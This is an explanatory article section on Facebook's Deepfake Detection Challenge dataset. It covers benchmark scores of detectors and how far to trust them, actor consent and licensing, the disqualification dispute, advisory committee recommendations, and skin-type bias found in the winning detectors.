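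Scores on the DFDC have risen a good deal. In 2021 LipForensics, which concentrates on the mouth, reached a video-level AUC of 73.5%. Most of its successors stayed below 80% until 2024. GenD, by Yermakov and colleagues, reached 87.1% in 2025, and *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Yang, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reported 89.5% in October 2026. *Generalizable Deepfake Detection Based on Forgery-aware Layer Masking and Multi-artifact Subspace Decomposition* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents another detector, FMSD, and *DBCF* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from two large image networks.

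| Detector | Year | DFDC | DFDC preview | Celeb-DF v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | 2021 | 73.5 | – | 82.4 |
| GenD | 2025 | 87.1 | – | 96.0 |
| FMSD | 2026 | 87.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 |
| DBCF | 2026 | 82.9 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | 89.5 | – | 95.1 |

All figures are video-level AUCs in percent, for detectors trained on FaceForensics++.

Much of the recent gain comes from starting with a very large image network and changing only a small part of it. GenD starts from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. When Yermakov and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of CLIP to separate real from fake, the AUC on the DFDC was 75.3%. Adjusting 0.03% of the network's parameters, which rescale the signals inside it, raised the AUC to 85.4%. Retraining every parameter instead lowered the AUC to 56.0%, little better than guessing, because the network quickly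 overfitted to FaceForensics++.

The DFDC is still harder for these detectors than Celeb-DF v2. Gu and colleagues suggest that Celeb-DF's fakes, though realistic, are fairly uniform, so they leave similar traces across clips. The DFDC is far more varied, and most of its test clips are degraded. The preview dataset, whose fakes were made with only two methods, is harder than Celeb-DF v2 but easier than the DFDC for FMSD, and the easiest of the three for DBCF.

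### How far to trust the scores

Small differences in this table mean very little. GenD's mean over five training runs is 86.4%, compared with the 87.1% listed here. Yang and colleagues ran two competing detectors themselves and got 89.3% and 88.3%, so their own detector leads the better of the two by 0.2 points on the DFDC.

How the videos are prepared can matter much more than that. Zhang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both tested the publicly released version of AltFreezing, a detector from 2023. Zhang and colleagues measured an AUC of 64.0% on the DFDC and 66.7% on the preview, while Gu and colleagues measured 71.7% and 79.3%. Researchers also sometimes mix up the two datasets. Gu and colleagues list a score of 74.0% for the detector FTCN under the preview, whereas Yermakov and colleagues list it under the full DFDC.

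Yermakov and colleagues had to leave out 296 of the 5,000 DFDC test clips, 185 real and 111 fake, because their software failed to find a face. These clips are probably among the hardest, with dark rooms, turned heads or heavy damage. If GenD scored them at random, its average AUC of 86.4% would fall to about 82%. No other dataset in their comparison lost more than 22 videos, which suggests that faces are harder to detect in the DFDC's footage.

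### What a good DFDC score predicts

The DFDC is still a difficult test despite its age, because a detector trained on FaceForensics++ has to handle new people, unfamiliar software and damaged video all at once. Yermakov and colleagues tested GenD on 14 datasets released between 2019 and 2025 and found that newer ones were not steadily harder. The DFDC was the fourth hardest for the CLIP version of GenD, which scored 97.8% on IDForge, from 2024, and 99.6% on a dataset from 2022. The hardest was DeepSpeak v2, from 2025, at 77.7%.

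They also trained separate detectors on datasets from 2019, 2021 and 2025. The one trained on DeepSpeak v2 did well on that dataset but poorly on several older ones, while the one trained on FaceForensics++ held up on most of the datasets. New forgeries do not contain all the difficulties of the old ones, so it makes sense to keep an old dataset in the test, but less sense to rely on it alone. Kwon and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no single dataset represents deepfakes in general.

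The DFDC is particularly unreliable for predicting which of several strong detectors will do best on newer fakes. Yermakov and colleagues compared five such detectors, including three versions of GenD. Forensics Adapter, from 2025, had the highest AUC on the DFDC (87.3%) but the lowest (75.6%) on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 dataset with 22 forgery methods. The version of GenD built on Meta's Perception Encoder had the lowest AUC on the DFDC (82.2%) and the highest on Celeb-DF++ (89.5%).

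Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on two recent datasets, MFFI and DDL, which they chose as closer to real-world conditions. On the DFDC, the detectors FMSD and Forensics Adapter have frame-level AUCs of 84.4% and 84.3%. On MFFI they fall to 75.9% and 76.5%. On DDL, FMSD rises to 92.2% while Forensics Adapter gets 83.4%. Researchers assembled these datasets too, so they are still an imperfect substitute for the deepfakes circulating online.

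A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a large platform would need. GenD catches only 30.4% of the DFDC fakes when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of the real clips. Effort, another detector from 2025, has a slightly lower AUC on the DFDC (85.4% against GenD's 86.4%) but catches 44.7% of the fakes at the same false-alarm rate.

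## How were consent, access and diversity handled?

According to Dolhansky and colleagues, the actors in the full DFDC agreed to be filmed, to appear in a machine-learning dataset, and to let machine-learning models alter their faces. In the preview paper, they mention an agreement to "the use and manipulation of their likenesses". Neither paper includes the text of the agreement, gives the actors' pay, mentions any review by an ethics committee, or explains whether actors who changed their minds could have their videos removed.

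Without the text of the agreement, some practical questions remain open, such as whether it allowed changes to the voice. The team converted the voices in some clips, but the fullest description of the agreement mentions only changes to the face, though the term "likeness" may well include the voice.

Some researchers now publish much more. In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) include the whole consent form for their dataset of 496 people speaking five languages. They paid participants £9 an hour for about 40 minutes, or roughly £6 each, and had approval from their institution's ethics committee. If a participant withdraws, the team deletes the recordings and every fake that uses that person's face or voice, and researchers who already have a copy must do the same. The team warns in the form that nobody can guarantee the recall of copies already handed out. Removing one person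 from the DFDC preview would also be feasible, because a file in the dataset lists the target and source of every swap, but neither DFDC paper mentions a procedure for it.

### Why Facebook paid actors

Facebook used consenting actors partly out of respect for the people shown. In the 2020 paper, Dolhansky and colleagues argue that anyone making a face-swap dataset in future should seek the agreement of each person in it, and they present the preview as a response to public criticism. They cite a March 2019 NBC News report about the millions of online photos that developers of facial recognition had collected without asking. Google released its dataset of 28 paid actors a month before the preview, not shortly after it as they write, and the preview paper already lists that dataset as having its participants' consent. Facebook was therefore not the first to use consenting actors, although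 the full DFDC has 34 times as many people as Google's dataset.

The other reason was legal. Facebook said in December 2019 that it had made agreements with the actors "so as to avoid restrictions that could hamper researchers' work". Training a detector on videos copied from the internet may infringe the uploader's copyright or the privacy rights of the people shown, and a university or company may refuse to take that risk. Facebook also had an enormous supply of its own users' videos but used none of them.

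Researchers had to request access to the preview dataset and accept its terms of service. When the contest opened, Facebook gave the full training set only to people who had agreed to its licence and been accepted into the challenge. It described these steps as a protection against misuse. In June 2020, Facebook announced that it would release the actors' unaltered videos, and acknowledged that the footage can also help people make better deepfakes. It expected the videos to help researchers develop "new generation and detection methods", and planned to open them to other kinds of AI research.

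### The half of the test without agreements

The private test set did not meet the consent standard that Facebook had set for the rest of the data. Dolhansky and colleagues do not report that the people in its 5,000 internet clips agreed to take part. Their table lists 960 people in the dataset and 960 who agreed, but those figures are correct only if these clips are left out. The best evidence that training on the DFDC helps detect real deepfakes comes from footage of people who, as far as the paper shows, never agreed to take part.

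Consent would have been hard to get for a test on deepfakes that were already circulating, because other people had chosen who appeared in them and tracing everyone shown would often have been impossible. Facebook did not release these clips, which limits the harm to the people shown but also prevents outside researchers from repeating the part of the test that most resembled real use.

### The disqualified winners

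Facebook held the entrants to a stricter standard. Two teams ranked ahead of Selim Seferbekov in the preliminary results lost their places because of the outside data they had used. The leading team, All Faces Are Real, had collected faces from CC-BY-licensed YouTube videos and from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* describes the dispute.

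The contest rules allowed outside data if every other entrant could use it free of charge and the team using it posted it on the contest forum before the deadline. The team All Faces Are Real said it had met both conditions. Facebook and Kaggle replied that it had broken separate rules on the documentation that winners had to provide, and asked for permissions or licences from the individuals in the data. The team had none and could not identify those people. It also said that Facebook believed some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights" but had not made clear which data.

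A CC-BY licence does not supply the permission that Facebook wanted, because it comes from the owner of a video's copyright, usually the person who made it, rather than from the people filmed. It lets anyone copy, edit or sell the video if they credit the owner. Suppose Dana films a street interview with Eli and uploads it under CC-BY. She cannot waive Eli's privacy rights for him, and he may not know that the video is online. The label can also be wrong, because the uploader chooses it and can mark a clip from a television programme as CC-BY without owning it.

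Facebook's principle was therefore reasonable, but the entrants had good grounds to complain about how it applied the rules. Several had asked during the contest what the rules on outside data meant. Seferbekov asked about YouTube videos and got no answer for three months. All Faces Are Real wanted to know why Kaggle had never explained that outside data must also satisfy the stricter rules for winners. The team had little recourse, since the contest rules limited what an entrant could recover in a dispute to $10.

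The team still appears in Facebook's final list, in seventh place with a log loss of 0.4453, presumably for the second of its two entries. Facebook asked the team for permissions that Facebook doesn't report having for its own internet clips. The cases differ somewhat, because prizewinners had to publish their work for others to use, while Facebook kept its clips private and used them only for scoring.

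### The Partnership on AI's committee

The Partnership on AI, one of the organisations behind the challenge, set up a steering committee that advised Facebook. Its members included Amazon, the BBC, Facebook, Microsoft, *The New York Times* and WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video. The Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity* describes the committee's work on the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and access to the finished models. WITNESS (2020) pointed out that the committee was formed too late to have a say in how Facebook built the dataset. Its members therefore could not influence the actors' agreement or the choice of people to film.

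WITNESS wanted detectors to be useful outside the United States and Europe. Journalists and activists at its meetings in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia had asked for cheap tools whose results they could explain to a sceptical public. They also worried about "shallowfakes", ordinary videos with a misleading caption or a slight edit, which face-swap detectors don't catch.

In March 2020 the Partnership on AI introduced the committee's recommendations in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*. The committee wanted journalists, fact-checkers and civil-society groups to have better access to detectors, and forgers to have none. These aims conflict because a forger with a copy of a detector can keep changing a fake until the detector no longer flags it. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue more generally that the more accessible detection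 becomes, the easier it is to circumvent.

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), the report recommended that developers publish their papers openly but share the code only with selected parties at first, then release it to everyone 6 to 12 months later. It also called for friendly teams to attack the models, for datasets that reflect the variety of real videos, and for wide consultation early enough to prevent bias in a dataset's design.

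Facebook followed some of this advice by having three universities attack the winning models before their public release. But it did not wait six months. The DFDC paper of June 2020, which appeared about ten weeks after the contest closed, already gives public addresses for the code of all five winners. The report came out less than three weeks before the contest closed, long after Facebook had told entrants that they must open-source their work to win a prize.

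### Who was in the videos

Dolhansky and colleagues roughly estimated that 74% of the 66 people in the preview dataset were female and 26% male, and that 68% were Caucasian, 20% African-American, 9% East Asian and 3% South Asian. That 3% is two people, far too few to show whether a detector works on South Asian faces. The researchers promised to improve the diversity of the final dataset.

The balance between the sexes improved, to about 54% female and 46% male by Facebook's count in December 2019. Other changes are harder to judge because the 2020 paper has no breakdown by age, ethnicity or skin tone. It describes the distribution of gender and appearance as balanced across the sets. That presumably means the training and test sets resembled each other, which could be true even if both had very few East Asian people.

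Kwon and colleagues criticised the DFDC for not controlling its mix of ages, sexes and races, and filled their own dataset, KoDF, mostly with Koreans to make up for the shortage of East Asian faces. They cited the breakdown of the preview's 66 people, misreading "south-Asian" as Southeast Asian. They were probably right about the shortage, since Facebook filmed in the United States, but the preview's percentages do not prove that there was one among the 960 people in the full dataset.

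### Casual Conversations

Facebook had planned to release the actors' unaltered footage in the second half of 2020. In 2021 Hazirbas and colleagues, with Canton Ferrer again as last author, presented Casual Conversations, a dataset of 45,186 videos of 3,011 people that appears to be most of that footage. The licence allows researchers to evaluate models on the dataset but not to train them with its labels. Hazirbas and colleagues explained this restriction by the dataset's limited size and its origin in a single country.

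They also added the age, gender and skin type labels that the DFDC lacked. The actors supplied their own age and gender. Eight raters judged each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very pale skin that always burns in the sun, to type VI, very dark skin that never burns. Each person was assigned the type with the most votes, and a vote counted half if the rater was unsure. The people are split about equally among types I and II, types III and IV, and types V and VI.

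Hazirbas and colleagues used these labels to check whether the contest's five winning detectors worked equally well for everyone. They matched the labels to 4,945 clips from the actors' half of the private test set and calculated each detector's log loss (lower is better) by skin type.

| Team | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
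| WM | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
| NTechLab | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

Seferbekov's model has the widest gap. Its log loss is equivalent to typically giving the right answer a probability of 86% on the lightest skin and 77% on the darkest. The Medics did slightly worse on type III than on type VI, and NTechLab did best on type IV, so Hazirbas and colleagues overstate the pattern when they write that every winner's log loss rises dramatically on darker skin.

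The pattern is more consistent for weighted precision, which penalises false alarms heavily. All five winners score worst on type VI and second worst on type V. Seferbekov's model drops from about 0.24 on type I to 0.045 on type VI. Part of such a drop could come from differences in the mix of real and fake clips between groups, which the paper does not report.

### Real people labeled as fake

Hazirbas and colleagues then looked at real videos that the detectors had mislabeled as fake. Seferbekov's model mislabeled 246 real clips, roughly one in ten, and NTechLab's mislabeled 142. People with skin types V and VI accounted for between 42% and 50% of each winning model's mistakes, although they make up only about a third of the people in Casual Conversations.

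All five winning detectors were wrong about the same 38 real videos, 19 of which show people with the two darkest skin types. If those types made up exactly a third of the real clips and the mistakes were independent, chance alone would produce 19 or more about one time in 40. The mistakes are not independent, though, because the 5,000 clips in the actors' half of the test set show only 260 people, and a few of them could account for many of the 38 videos. The pattern across all five detectors is better evidence than this small group of videos, but both depend on the same 260 people.

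The paper uses "false negatives" for real videos of dark-skinned people that the detectors labelled as fake. Both DFDC papers, like most work on deepfakes, would call these errors false positives, so a reader who takes the label in its usual sense will conclude that the detectors missed fakes of dark-skinned people. On a social network, missing a fake would let it through, while labelling a real video as fake could discredit it.

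Hazirbas and colleagues suggest several causes but don't test them. The rest of the DFDC may have been less balanced than the clips they tested. The winners may have sampled or altered their training images in ways that favoured some groups. Because Facebook had not supplied labels for skin type, entrants could not easily check for the problem or correct it. Poor lighting is an unlikely cause, since four of the five winners had a slightly lower log loss on dark videos than on bright ones.

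The Fitzpatrick scale is a poor measure for this purpose because it describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, which raters cannot see in a video. Hazirbas and colleagues acknowledge that three of its six types cover white skin, two cover brown skin and only one covers black skin, and that other researchers have found the scale unreliable. Type VI therefore combines people whose skin looks quite different, and differences between neighbouring types deserve little weight.

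Newer detectors still perform unevenly across demographic groups. In 2026, Segna and colleagues found that the gaps varied with the detector and its training data, and that a single overall score could hide them. According to AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly?*, a recent international competition on fairness in deepfake detection showed that careful design can narrow such gaps, but also that entrants can game the fairness measures.

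### Did later datasets ask for consent?

For KoDF, Kwon and colleagues explained the purpose to 403 paid participants, stressed that their faces might be manipulated, and had each sign a formal agreement. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, recruited 500 people through the website Prolific, asked for their consent to appear in a public dataset without other identifying information, and included the consent statement in an appendix. They chose equal numbers of men and women, but all the participants were native English speakers living in the United States.

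Yet Segna and colleagues write that the vast majority of deepfake datasets still use videos of public figures or internet users without their explicit consent. Of the four recent multilingual datasets they compare, only their own has such consent.

Celeb-DF++, from 2025, is a prominent example of the older approach. Li and colleagues made its 53,196 fakes from the same 590 YouTube interviews they had used for Celeb-DF in 2019. Dolhansky and colleagues counted no consenting subjects in that earlier dataset. Li and colleagues chose celebrities because viewers notice flaws more readily in a familiar face, and because celebrities seem to be the main targets of deepfakes. The first reason applies more to human viewers than to detectors, which can work without recognizing celebrities. The second is stronger, because testing a detector on hired strangers doesn't show how well it protects the people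 forgers imitate most often. The reused interviews also lack diversity. Of the 59 celebrities, 88.1% are Caucasian, compared with 68% of the people in the DFDC preview.
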